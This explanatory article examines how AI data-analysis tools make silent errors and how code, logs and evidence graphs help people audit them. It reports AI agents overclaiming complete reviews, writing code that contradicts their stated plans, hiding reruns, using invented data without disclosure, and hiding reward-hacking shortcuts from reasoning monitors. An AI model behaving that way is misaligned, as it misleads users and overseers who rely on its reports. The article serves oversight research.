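Users also can't rely on the tool to disclose the omission. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. These were general review tasks, but an analytics tool that reads only four of five regional sales files could fail in the same way.

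A brief admission may not be enough either. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent (2026) had a model answer questions about coding agents' work. It scored 52.0% when it read the agents' reports and 92.7% when it read the full record. Where a report was too vague to answer a question, adding another mention of the event made no detectable difference, but adding the evidence raised the score by about 19 points. "Duplicates may remain" is therefore much less useful than "No duplicates removed; 214 email addresses appear more than once".

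To produce the second sentence, a tool needs a list of questions that doesn't depend on its code. A firm could require the tool to report on duplicates, missing values, test accounts, units and date ranges in every analysis, and to write "not checked" where that is true. Such a checklist covers only known problems, but it lets readers see which of those checks were skipped.

### Changing one assumption and running again

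A tool can shorten a long list of assumptions by testing which ones matter. It changes one assumption, keeps everything else the same, reruns the code and shows how much the result changes. The user can then start with the assumptions that change the result most. This extends the idea of calculating every reading of "churn" to choices the user never thought of as ambiguous.

Some assumptions matter only in combination, however. Suppose a delivery firm asks for its typical delivery time. About 2% of its orders are cancelled ones that the system closes after 24 hours, which it records as the delivery time. The tool leaves these orders out and uses the median, and reports 35 minutes:

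| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled orders left out | 35 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Cancelled orders included | 36 minutes | 70 minutes |

Including the cancelled orders changes the result by one minute, and switching to the mean changes it by five. Making both changes together doubles the result, even though both assumptions look harmless.

Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, propose a measure called DECIDE that takes such combinations into account. For a choice i, it is

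DECIDE(i) = Λ_b [ Φ_j f(j, b) ]

Here f(j, b) is the result when choice i takes option j and the other choices stay fixed in combination b. Φ measures the spread of the results across options, for example the highest minus the lowest. Λ summarises those spreads over all combinations, for example as their average. In the delivery example, the choice about cancelled orders moves the result by 1 minute under the median and 30 under the mean, an average of 15.5. The choice between median and mean moves it by 5 or 34 minutes, depending on how cancelled orders are handled, an average of 19.5, so neither choice now looks harmless.

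The same thing happens in real data. Rewolinski and colleagues re-examined a disputed study of whether hurricanes with female names are deadlier, varying seven analysis choices. Whether to take the logarithm of storm damage had almost no effect when averaged over the other choices, but it ranked third of the seven when the measure included its combinations with them. Averages can also hide rare but serious harm. In an artificial example with 12 choices, the one that mattered least on average could do the most harm in the worst case.

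The number of runs needed to check every combination grows quickly. With ten choices of two options each, the tool needs 11 runs to change one choice at a time and 1,024 to try every combination. Testing each change alone and every pair of changes takes 56 runs, which would have caught the delivery problem and is feasible for a query that runs in seconds.

The tool must also leave unrelated code unchanged when it revises an assumption. When Wu's system rewrote only the code linked to one revised assumption, 83% of the new programs compiled, meaning that they were at least valid Python. Rewriting the whole program always produced valid code but changed far more of it, so a different result might come from an accidental second change. A tool could avoid both problems by writing each assumption as a named setting at the top of the program, such as `include_cancelled = False`. It could then change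 the setting and rerun the analysis without generating new code.

Reruns cannot test a choice that nobody has listed, and Rewolinski and colleagues warn that leaving one out changes the ranking of the rest. Reruns also cannot show which option is right. The delivery firm's tool can show that cancelled orders affect the result, but someone still has to know that the 24 hours in the database is when the system closes an order.

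## What showing the generated code does and does not reveal

Some tools show their code as well as listing their assumptions. The argument for doing so is that a computer does exactly what its code specifies, so anyone who can read the code can see how the tool arrived at a figure. Xu and colleagues make a similar claim for OpenAI's in-house agent, whose links to query results are meant to let users "verify every step of the analysis".

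Visible code lets a reader check part of a result, and someone who runs the same code on the same data will normally get the same figure. But as with the churn query, the reader can't tell whether the figure is right without also knowing what the user wanted and what the data contain.

### When the words don't match the code

Users who can't read the code depend on the explanation, which may not match the code. A plan given to the model can be just as misleading. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 redo a published analysis of 7,802 eyes treated for a retinal disease. In nine runs, they gave the model a detailed plan that excluded the number of eye injections from the main formula and explained why. One run failed completely, and the code in the other eight included the number of injections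 anyway.

In nine further runs, the model had to write its own plan. The most detailed of these plans also excluded injections, but the code again included them. Anyone who checked only the plan would have missed this discrepancy.

The model's written results were more reliable about numbers, which matched the code's output in nearly all runs. Comparing the text with the output would therefore not have exposed the wrong formula, and a reviewer had to compare the formula with the plan instead.

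Language models can also overlook such a mismatch. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), researchers removed an adjustment for latitude from a model but left the accompanying paper's claim that the model included it. They planted six other errors, each in its own copy of the project, and had language models grade every copy. The original project got 95%. The only error that lowered the mark substantially was a script that generated random numbers, which the project presented as data from the US Geological Survey. One of the seven graders still gave that copy full marks.

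When a tool's written explanation and its code disagree, the code is better evidence of what the tool calculated, provided that this code produced the result. In one of the eye hospital runs, a script crashed and the summary gave the results of a corrected rerun without mentioning the change.

### A silent error in three lines of SQL

Suppose that a shop has three orders of $100 each and a manager asks, "How much are our paid orders worth?" All three customers have paid, so the answer is $300. To leave out any unpaid orders, the tool joins the orders to a table of payments and adds up the amounts:

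```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount) AS total
FROM orders o
JOIN payments p ON p.order_id = o.order_id;
```

The query returns $400. One customer paid in two instalments, so the payments table has two rows for that order, and the join produces a row for each of them:

| Order | Order amount | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $100 | $100 |
| 3 | $100 | $50 |
| 3 | $100 | $50 |

The sum therefore counts order 3 twice. The database raises no error, and an explanation such as "adds up the value of every order that has a payment" would sound right to the manager. The code doesn't look wrong either. It gave correct answers until the first customer paid in instalments, so an analyst could have tested and approved it a month earlier. To find the error, a reader has to know that one order can have several payments, which is a fact about the data.

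Two counts expose it:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) AS joined_rows,
       COUNT(DISTINCT o.order_id) AS orders
FROM orders o
JOIN payments p ON p.order_id = o.order_id;
```

This returns four rows but only three orders. If each order is supposed to count once, the two numbers should be equal. The repair is to check whether an order has a payment instead of attaching every payment to it:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount) AS total
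FROM orders o
WHERE EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM payments p
              WHERE p.order_id = o.order_id);
```

This returns $300. With `SUM(DISTINCT o.amount)`, the first query would return $100, even though the change looks as if it removes the duplicate. `DISTINCT` counts each different amount only once, and all three orders have the same amount.

With three orders, the manager would probably notice an extra $100. But if 10,000 customers each place a $100 order and 200 of them pay in two instalments, the first query returns $1.02 million instead of $1 million, and hardly anyone would question it.

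A row count would also have exposed one of the worst errors in Wu and colleagues' study. In that run, the program split the patients' follow-up into too many intervals and produced 83,088 rows, compared with 35,949 in the published analysis. The error raised the statistical model's concordance, which measures how often a model ranks two cases in the right order, from 0.749 to 0.867. Because this made the model look better, someone who saw only the final output would have had no reason to suspect an error.

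### Other errors that leave a plausible result

Xu and colleagues list three common causes of silent errors in SQL. The first is the many-to-many join, a worse version of the problem above. If an order has two payments and three deliveries, joining its payments to its deliveries produces six rows.

Another error is a filter in the wrong place. To count new customers in March, a query should find each customer's first order and then keep those from March. If it discards all other months first, every customer who bought something in March looks new. Programmers often filter early to make queries faster, so this code may look like good practice.

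The remaining cause is missing values, called nulls in SQL. If five of ten orders are complete, two are cancelled and three have no status, the condition `status <> 'cancelled'` keeps only the five complete orders. It may look as if it keeps the three without a status too, but SQL treats a comparison with a missing value as unknown and drops the row. Missing values can also change averages. If two customers give a rating of 5 and two give none, SQL returns an average of 5, while a program that first replaces missing ratings with zeros returns 2.5.

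When Claude wrote its own plan for the eye hospital data, seven of the nine runs analysed 5,794 eyes for the first outcome instead of 5,978. The researchers traced the error in all six chat and coding runs to a single missing character in the code, which made a condition "less than" instead of "less than or equal to".

A script can also locate a variable it needs and then not use it. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that analysed the water balance of large river basins but failed to weight each map cell by the share of it that was land. The resulting figure was within a few per cent of the correct one. The script had located the variable that holds the cells' areas, so someone skimming the code could easily have assumed that it handled areas properly. Agents restricted to a catalogue of validated tools solved 82% of such tasks on the first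 attempt, against about 5% when they wrote their own code, though the experiment had only seven tasks.

In another of their cases, every operation worked as intended, but the comparison was invalid. An agent subtracted a reconstruction of past weather from a climate model's projection and interpreted the difference as climate change. But the difference also included the model's own bias. The standard method is to subtract the same model's simulation of the past, which has much the same bias, so most of the bias cancels out. A firm would make the same mistake, with a single subtraction in its code, if it subtracted last year's sales from a forecast that always runs 5% too high and reported the difference as growth.

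### Data leakage

Some analytics tools also build models that predict, for example, which customers will leave. The tool trains the model on past customers and tests it on others whose outcomes are known. Data leakage occurs when the model receives information that it would not have when making a real prediction. The model then performs better on the test than it will in real use.

Suppose the customer table has a column for the date of the final invoice. Only customers who have left have such a date, so a model that uses the column to predict who will leave will look almost perfect in the test and be useless for current customers. The code shows only the column's name, so a reader can't spot the problem without knowing when the firm fills the column in. To avoid this problem, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends specifying when the prediction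 is made and removing every variable that isn't available by then. It also lists implausibly high accuracy from one or a few variables as a warning sign, which a reader can notice without knowing how to program.

Leakage can also come from the order of two steps, and then a trained reader can see it in the code:

```python
X, y = SMOTE().fit_resample(X, y)
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y)
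```

SMOTE creates artificial examples of a rare group, here customers who left, by blending similar real ones. The second line then splits the data into training and test sets. In this order, an artificial customer in the training set can be a near-copy of a real one in the test set. The program should split the data first and add artificial customers only to the training set. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a widely used churn dataset, cites a catalogue of 294 papers in 17 fields with documented leakage, so trained researchers also make such mistakes.

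Current AI models vary widely in how well they avoid leakage. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) had agents build forecasts and state how well they expected them to score. The data came in periods called eras, and neighbouring eras overlapped, so testing on randomly chosen eras leaked information. In 26 of the 28 runs that did this, the agent overstated its score by more than 0.2. In one group of tasks, Anthropic's Sonnet used random eras in 18 of 35 runs, the more expensive Opus in five, and Fable, which cost 15 times as much per run as Sonnet, in none. Telling agents to keep neighbouring eras apart also helped, and none of those agents overstated its score by more than 0.049.

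An agent that picks whatever improves its score will tend to pick leaking variables. *LeakBench* (2026) found this with agents that build clinical prediction models. Its main measure, AUPRC, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds rare cases with few false alarms. On data from several hospitals, a leaking model appeared to score 0.28, but scored 0.14 without the leak. The choice of measure can also hide the problem. In a test on real patient data, leakage raised AUPRC by 0.38 but raised AUROC, a more familiar measure of how well a model ranks cases, by only 0.07. All four small language models in the study chose leaking variables, though they passed 67% to 83% of the individual checks.

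### How often analyses go wrong

*Fail Loudly* (2026) counts silent errors, which are wrong answers delivered without warning. On 1,054 data analysis tasks, DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own work, made 405 silent errors (38%) and gave no answer 84 times. RADAR, the paper's own system, which intervenes during the run, reduced these numbers to 289 (27%) and 24. However, a larger share of RADAR's failures were silent, with about twelve silent errors for every missing answer, compared with about five for DS-STAR.

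SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026) summarises an October 2026 study of 220 data science tasks. It reports that most of the agents' solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or a badly designed test, even with stronger models and more elaborate harnesses. Solutions with leakage also tended to report higher accuracy, so choosing the solution with the highest reported accuracy would favour flawed ones. SnipVote is a digest with AI-written summaries, and it gives no exact rate.

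The eye hospital study shows how errors in code can end up in the written summary. A clinician judged eight of the 17 summaries from completed runs fully satisfactory. Seven had smaller problems, and two had clinically meaningful errors. In one of those two, the program with too many rows had reversed the direction of an effect, and the summary stated that patients with better vision at the start kept good vision for a shorter time. The summary described this result as paradoxical but not as a sign of a mistake. The other summary described one drug as better for an outcome on which the published study had found no difference. These runs took place between February and July 2026, and newer models may do better.

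*Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests newer models on business tasks such as dashboards and budgets, still finds many errors of this kind. In its dashboard tasks, 66.9% of the data sources with the required structure scored zero for their values. One task asked whether discount offers had paid off for members and non-members. Members whose card was declined lost their benefits after seven days, but their contracts stayed in the records for weeks, so counting everyone with a contract as a member gave the wrong table. Only Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at its highest effort setting got it right. Successful runs checked definitions against a second source, but a user can't tell from the final query alone whether a run did this.

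The agents' forecasts were also too confident. The ranges they gave should have contained the true value 80% of the time but did so only 44.8% of the time. In biology, *OmicsBench* (2026) found that agents usually failed by carrying out the analysis incorrectly rather than by giving no answer. The most common failure was submitting far more or far fewer results than the task required.

Kuznetsov and colleagues cite two tests from 2024, DSBench and ScienceAgentBench, in which the best agents solved 34.1% and 32.4% of the tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. None of the newer studies gives an error rate for ordinary office questions. Many of their tasks are much harder than "How much are our paid orders worth?", so 27% or 38% probably overstates the error rate for simple requests to a well-kept database. But a firm with undocumented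 tables could do worse.

### Flaws in the answer keys

Researchers need reference answers to count errors, but those answers can also have faults. Wu and colleagues tested the published analysis they used as a reference and found that several key variables violated an assumption of its statistical method. The original code also ignored that two eyes can belong to the same patient. Claude copied this flaw, and the scoring did not penalize it. Claude never checked the method's assumption in the first 27 runs, but when the researchers later asked for diagnostic checks, it ran them in 17 of 18 runs.

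A wrong method can produce a nearly correct number. In the eight runs that wrongly included the number of injections in the formula, the key figure was a hazard ratio, which measures how much faster patients with better initial vision reached a target. The reference value was 1.434. Four runs came within about 0.01 of it, so a test that compared only this figure would have passed them. The other four got between 1.219 and 1.264.

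*BioStudyBench* (2026), a set of 25 tasks based on recent biomedical papers, warns that an analysis can fall outside the range counted as correct even when a competent reviewer would find no major methodological error. Its pass rates therefore measure agreement with the papers. It also describes models that calculated the right estimate but misstated the conclusion, an error that checking only the number would miss.

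Reading the code carefully can't reveal an error when the task description leaves the right answer open. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) had language models look for defects in scientific code using the task description but no tests. Of 81 defective programs, seven went undetected in all sixteen readings in one version of the experiment, and 19 programs did in the other. Two raters judged that four of the seven and 13 of the 19 had defects that depended on something the description left open. The study also found contradictions between the benchmark's instructions, and tests too weak to tell different outputs apart.

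Grades can depend as much on the grading rules as on the answers. For one set of forecasts in *Argo-Bench*, the average grade fell from 84.7 to 6.0 when the researchers used a stricter reference, although the forecasts were typically off by only 1.57%. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *DSGym* that agents can solve a substantial share of the tasks in existing benchmarks without using the data, so a high score may partly reflect general knowledge.

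Coding tests can contain many faulty tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%) in the test's previous version. That figure doesn't carry over to data analysis, but it is a good reason not to read much into a difference of a few points between two models' scores.

### What each display gives someone who can't read code

Products differ in how much of their work they show the user. Bai, Huang and Li (2026), in *Demonstration of BobFlow*, argue that conversations with services such as ChatGPT and Claude give analysts little view of the data or the intermediate steps. They are promoting a rival design, however, and what analysts can see depends on which version of a product they use. In the eye hospital study, the chat version of Claude could not run scripts on the user's computer, while Claude Code saved its R or Python programs there as files that a colleague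 could open later. Cowork, the most independent of the three versions, could choose its programming language. In several runs it used Python although the original analysis was in R, which is awkward for a reviewer who knows only R.

Databricks' Genie Code works in notebooks, documents that alternate blocks of code with their output. A user who can't follow the code can still look at the table below each block. BobFlow, built by Bai and colleagues, instead draws the analysis as a diagram that connects boxes such as "Filter" and "Join" in the order the data pass through them. The user can inspect the agent's past actions in the diagram and give feedback.

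The $400 error is a useful test of these displays:

| Display | What it shows | What a user who can't read code could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Code on request | The three-line query | The names of the two tables |
| Steps in words | "Matched orders with payments and added up the order amounts" | That the tool used payments, but not that it counted an order twice |
| Intermediate tables | The four joined rows | Order 3 appears twice |
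| Diagram | Orders and payments leading to a join, then a sum | The sequence of steps, and the extra row if the boxes include row counts |

Code on request is the only one of the four options that a colleague can rerun and correct, though it looks like the weakest for this user. Steps in words are the easiest to read and probably the easiest to believe. Intermediate tables work well for three orders, but with 10,000, a preview of the first 20 rows would probably contain no duplicates. Row counts scale better. It takes a few seconds to read "10,000 orders before the join, 10,200 rows after it", and anyone who knows the shop can ask where the extra 200 rows came from.

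An assistant that works inside a spreadsheet, such as Microsoft's Copilot in Excel, can write its calculation as formulas, so users can click on a cell and check one row by hand. But formulas can also be wrong without showing an error. If the assistant uses a standard lookup formula to fetch the payment for each order, it gets only the first match. For the same three orders, the formula returns $100, $100 and $50, for a total of $250.

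## Logs of everything the tool tried

The code that a tool displays is usually only the last version it wrote. Suppose that a shop emails a discount offer to half its customers, chosen at random, and the manager asks whether the email increased spending. The tool makes four attempts:

| Attempt | What the tool ran | What it got back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average spending per customer, from the table `sales_2026` | Error: no such table |
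| 2 | The same, from the table `sales` | $52 with the email, $52 without |
| 3 | Only customers who bought something | $81 with, $80 without |
| 4 | Only customers under 35 | $48 with, $41 without |

It then reports that the email increased spending among younger customers by 17%. The code for attempt 4 has no mistakes, and a colleague who reruns it will get the same two averages. But the colleague won't learn from that code that the email made no difference overall. If spending rose among younger customers but not overall, older customers who got the email probably spent less than older customers who didn't, which the manager would want to know before sending it to everyone.

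The table is a very short log. It shows that the tool looked at younger customers only after two broader comparisons had found almost nothing. That doesn't prove the 17% wrong, since younger customers may really have responded. The log also includes the analyses the tool dropped, which the final code leaves out.

Data lineage is a different record, which lists the systems that supplied each table's data and the programs that changed it. When a logging fault caused a dip in OpenAI's count of connector use, the code that counted the records could have been correct. Someone looking for the cause had to go back to the system that produced the records. A log of the analysis begins when the user types the request, so it doesn't cover anything that went wrong in the data before then.

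The log may also include the model's written reasoning, the text the model produces while working out what to do next. This text is the model's own account of its work, whereas the harness can record a query and the database's reply without relying on that account. If the reasoning mentions a check for duplicates but the log contains no such query, the check didn't happen.

### What to record, and what each item is for

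| Item | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| The request, word for word | Whether the analysis answers the question the user asked |
| The model's name and version | Whether a new model explains a change in the answers |
| A snapshot of the data | Whether a figure changed because the data did |
| Every version of the code | What the tool tried, dropped and altered |
| Every output | Whether the reported figure is really what the code returned, and whether other attempts gave different ones |
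| Errors | Whether the tool worked around a failure, for example by skipping a file that wouldn't load |
| Edits by people | Who changed an assumption or a line of code, and when |
| The final text | Whether each sentence matches an output |

An exact rerun needs the final code, the data snapshot, the software versions and any random seed (the starting number that fixes a program's "random" choices). The snapshot is often the hardest to keep. If a firm calculates third-quarter churn on 1 October and reruns the code in December without a snapshot, cancellations recorded late may have changed the table, and nobody can tell whether a different figure comes from an error or from newer data. Many data platforms can query a table as it was at an earlier time, but usually only for a limited period.

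Asking the tool the same question again is not a rerun, because the model may write different code. Even a successful rerun shows only that the result follows from the code. The query that counted one order twice would pass, since it returns $400 every time. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* treats rerunning the code as a separate job from checking the code and checking the data, and uses reruns to establish which reported results are right.

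The log can also record what the tool planned before it saw any results. *ProbeAudit* (2026), a method for testing how AI systems choose experiments, recommends that an agent declare its options, its measure of success and its budget in advance. At each step, the log records what the agent believes, which experiment it proposes and how much of the budget that experiment would use. A log that contains only the winning experiment can't show whether the agent had good evidence for choosing it or was lucky. In the email example, a plan to compare all customers, written before attempt 2, would have made it obvious that the focus on under-35s was added later. *ProbeAudit* reports no results for language models, so it is unclear how well they would keep to such plans.

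### An auditor with and without the log

The best-known test of whether logs help is *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), which examined two "AI scientists", Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. These systems carry out a whole machine-learning study, from the idea to the finished paper, by writing and running code, as AI analytics tools do.

The researchers invented a task, Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, so that it couldn't have appeared in the models' training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether its label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The system has to build a program that predicts the labels. Because the researchers made the data, they could control its difficulty and plant errors in it.

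They looked for four pitfalls:

- **Inappropriate benchmark selection** means testing a method on datasets that flatter it. The systems had to choose four of 20 datasets. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of its selections, whatever the order. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five levels when it could see earlier methods' scores, and 18.0% when it couldn't.
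- **Data leakage** would occur here if a system used the test data to build its program. The researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test items the wrong label, so an honest program should score no more than about 80% or 70%. They found no system that had peeked at the test data.
- **Metric misuse** means reporting whichever measure looks best. The researchers offered two equally good measures and found no sign of this, but some choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only one measure in all 20 runs that listed that measure first, and both measures in 17 of the 20 runs that listed it second.
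- **Post-hoc selection bias** means trying many methods and reporting the one that happened to score best on the test data, a form of selective reporting. The researchers took five attempts and reversed their test scores, so that the worst attempt on the other data now looked best on the test. The AI Scientist v2 had never picked that attempt before the swap, and picked it in 49% of trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

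In the leakage experiment, the researchers also unexpectedly found that the systems used only part of the data or made up a new dataset in several runs. Three runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy, far above the limit. Agent Laboratory used partial or invented data in two runs, and neither paper disclosed it. The researchers found the partial dataset by reading the code, and learned from the log that the system had invented the other dataset to make training or prototyping faster. An analytics tool could similarly run a slow query on a sample of the orders and present the total as if it covered all of them.

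Luo and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit 200 projects for each pitfall. Half the projects had the pitfall, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The auditor saw either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code:

| Pitfall | Accuracy with paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
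| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did no better than chance. Luo and colleagues credit the logs with most of the improvement in detecting benchmark selection, metric misuse and post-hoc selection, because these faults lie in choices made during the run. For data leakage, they credit the code, where a reader can see the program mix the test data into the training data. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure the separate effects of the logs and the code, since the auditor never got one without the other.

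The researchers also had to plant the leaks themselves, and they edited the logs to match. Real leaks may be less conspicuous. Any one of these faults is also unlikely to affect half of a firm's analyses. If ten in 100 analyses had the fault, an auditor with the same overall rates would catch about eight and wrongly flag 27 of the 90 sound ones, so someone would have to check 35 warnings to find eight real problems.

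The study also shows why the log should name the model. Anthropic had deprecated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which The AI Scientist v2 originally used to write code, so Luo and colleagues had to use OpenAI's o3-mini instead. A firm can rerun old code after a model becomes unavailable, but it can't find out what that model would have done with a slightly different request.

### How the log is organised

Luo and colleagues' auditor was a small model from 2025. Newer auditors are stronger but still miss problems. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) introduces a research agent that keeps structured records of its work. Its developers inserted the same number of errors into the work of each of three systems and had the same kind of auditor look for them.

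The auditors did worse on the records of the other two systems. Kosmos supplied 50 separate bundles of notebooks, transcripts and files, and the other system, a coding agent, left a single folder with its logs, code, data and figures. Even auditors running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, missed errors when the evidence was in the record but scattered across separate experiments. The developers were testing their own product, so the size of its advantage may not hold elsewhere, but scattered evidence is plausibly harder to use.

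An office log can have the same fault. If it records the row count in step 3, the join in step 17 and the total in step 40, it contains all the evidence of a double-counted order, but a reviewer has to know that the three entries are related.

### Tying each claim to its evidence

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, try to solve this by having the agent link its evidence as it works. Their agent builds a graph, a network of points joined by arrows, with two kinds of points and three kinds of arrows:

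V = V_data ∪ V_claim

E = E_comp ∪ E_ground ∪ E_derive

The points V are the original tables, every value calculated from them, and claims in ordinary language. The arrows E show that one value was calculated from another, that a claim describes a value, or that a claim follows from other claims.

Suppose the agent has to report on a firm's revenue. It goes through these steps:

1. The agent writes code that reads the sales table and calculates `growth`, which comes out at 12.3%. The system analyses the code and automatically adds arrows from the table to `growth`.
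2. The agent uses a command called `bind` to attach a sentence to that value: "Third-quarter revenue grew 12.3% on the year before." The command works only on a value that exists in the running program, so the agent can't attach a sentence to a number it never calculated.
3. A second command, `infer`, adds a claim that rests on earlier ones, along with the reason. From this sentence and another that puts second-quarter growth at 8%, the agent might derive "Growth is speeding up."
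4. The agent submits its answer, and the system keeps only the claims in the answer and everything they depend on.

A conclusion is traceable if a reader can follow the arrows back from each of its claims to the original data. A traceable conclusion can still be false. For example, the agent could attach "Profit grew 12.3%" to the same value, and `bind` would accept it. But a reviewer who doubts the sentence can look up that value and see that the code calculated revenue rather than profit.

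The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to work this way, rewarding it for code that ran, for inferences that a second model judged valid and for good final answers. They tested it on four sets of data analysis tasks. Their main measure of evidence is the grounding rate, the share of an answer's claims that a language model acting as judge can support from the evidence the tool exposes:

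| Agent | Overall task score | Grounding rate |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGraph (Qwen3-8B) | 73.68 | 87.61% |
| Ordinary agent, Qwen3-8B | 62.35 | 59.52% |
| Ordinary agent, Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.22 | 73.57% |
| Ordinary agent, GPT-5.4 | 72.01 | 78.52% |

The comparison with the ordinary Qwen3-8B agent is the most informative, because both agents start from the same model. Jin and colleagues report a 14-point lead in grounding over Claude 4.5 Opus, which they call the strongest ordinary agent because it had the best task score. GPT-5.4 had better grounding than Claude, and the lead over it is nine points. Both models are now several versions old. Even with the graph, the judge found no support for about one claim in eight.

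An agent with a high grounding rate can still give poor answers. When the researchers left out the training on complete analyses, the grounding rate rose to 95.01% while the task score fell to 37.78. A firm that judged its tool only by how many sentences had a source would have preferred this version, even though its statements often failed to answer the question.

VeriGraph's evidence chain can't replace the log, because it leaves out whatever the answer doesn't depend on. In the email example, it would link the 17% to attempt 4 and drop the comparison of all customers.

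In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to AI research. Their system, XCIENTIST, specifies at each stage which implementation, comparisons and files a study must have. It is built to prevent claim drift, which they define as an unresolved mismatch between an accepted claim and the sources, code or experiments that are supposed to support it. In their own audit of three research topics, XCIENTIST had a lower drift rate than each of three rival systems in every comparison, but the rate still ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%, or about one claim in six at the upper end.

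### Length and private data

Few managers will read a full log, because an agent may write and discard several long queries before one works. The harness could generate a summary with one line per attempt, like the table at the start of this section, and link each line to the full code and output. The harness should build this summary directly from the log rather than ask a model to write it, because a model might leave out important attempts.

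Logs also copy data. If a personnel manager asks about average pay by department, the log may contain every salary the query read. A colleague who opens that log could then see salaries the database would have hidden, unless the log has the same access restrictions. If the firm deletes a customer's record from its database, copies may remain in old logs and snapshots. Removing those copies makes an exact rerun of the analysis impossible, so even a firm with a legal duty to keep logs has to decide how much data to keep in them.

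One compromise is to store row counts and a hash, a short code calculated from the data that will almost certainly change if the data change. The log then contains no names or salaries, and a reviewer can still confirm that a rerun used the same data. However, the reviewer can't see the intermediate rows, which would have shown that order 3 appeared twice.

### When the written reasoning leaves things out

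Some tools, such as OpenAI's in-house agent, show the model's written reasoning, which is in plain language and often explains why the model dropped an approach. Reviewers still need the log, because a model can take a step without mentioning it in its reasoning, and training can make this more common.

Dragan and Popa (2026) describe such a case at Google in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In training, a model learns to produce solutions that score well, so it may learn to take shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Google penalised shortcuts, and in one run it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

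According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was giving up shortcuts when it was probably taking more of them. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the frequency of these words stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

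Google gives this training run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The run was small and didn't feed into any released model, so its figures don't show how often a current analytics tool hides a step. But even at the start, before the penalty had much effect, the model's reasoning left out about one shortcut in nine. If a tool's reasoning doesn't mention using a sample or skipping a file, that is weak evidence that the tool didn't do so.

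The queries and outputs are better evidence if the harness records them automatically and the agent can't edit the record. A query that ran on only 10,000 of 200,000 orders will then be in the log even if the model doesn't mention it.

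## Many defensible analyses of the same data

A tool can write correct code, state every assumption and keep a complete log, and still mislead the person who asked, because another equally sound analysis of the same data would have given a different answer. Suppose that a chain has 60 shops and that 20 of them began to stay open later on 1 June. In September the manager asks whether the longer hours increased sales. The tool compares how much those 20 shops grew since the previous summer with how much the other shops grew. It has to choose the shops for the comparison and decide what to do about a three-week heatwave:

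| Comparison | All summer weeks | Heatwave weeks left out |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 other shops | +5% | +3% |
| Only the 15 in city centres | +1% | −1% |

Forty shops give a steadier comparison than 15, but the 15 are more like the late-opening shops if most of those are in city centres. The heatwave was unusual, but the shops traded during it. An analysis is defensible if a competent reviewer finds no major methodological error in it, and all four would probably qualify. These four all estimate the same effect, unlike the four churn figures in the earlier example, which measured different things. A manager might extend the hours everywhere after seeing only the +5%, or cancel them after seeing only the −1%.

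### Forking paths and p-hacking

Statisticians worried about this long before AI. They usually judge a result by its p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until the p-value falls below that limit. Suppose a discount email has no effect on anyone and an analyst tests it separately in ten age groups. The chance that at least one group shows a significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

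The same problem can arise when the analyst runs only one test. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken made this argument in 2013 and called the problem the garden of forking paths. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) summarises their argument as saying that a p-value can be invalid if the analyst chose the test after seeing the data. For example, an analyst might notice on a chart that customers under 35 spent more, and then test only that group. This is not dishonest, but if customers over 60 had stood out, the analyst would have tested them instead. The p-value assumes that the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

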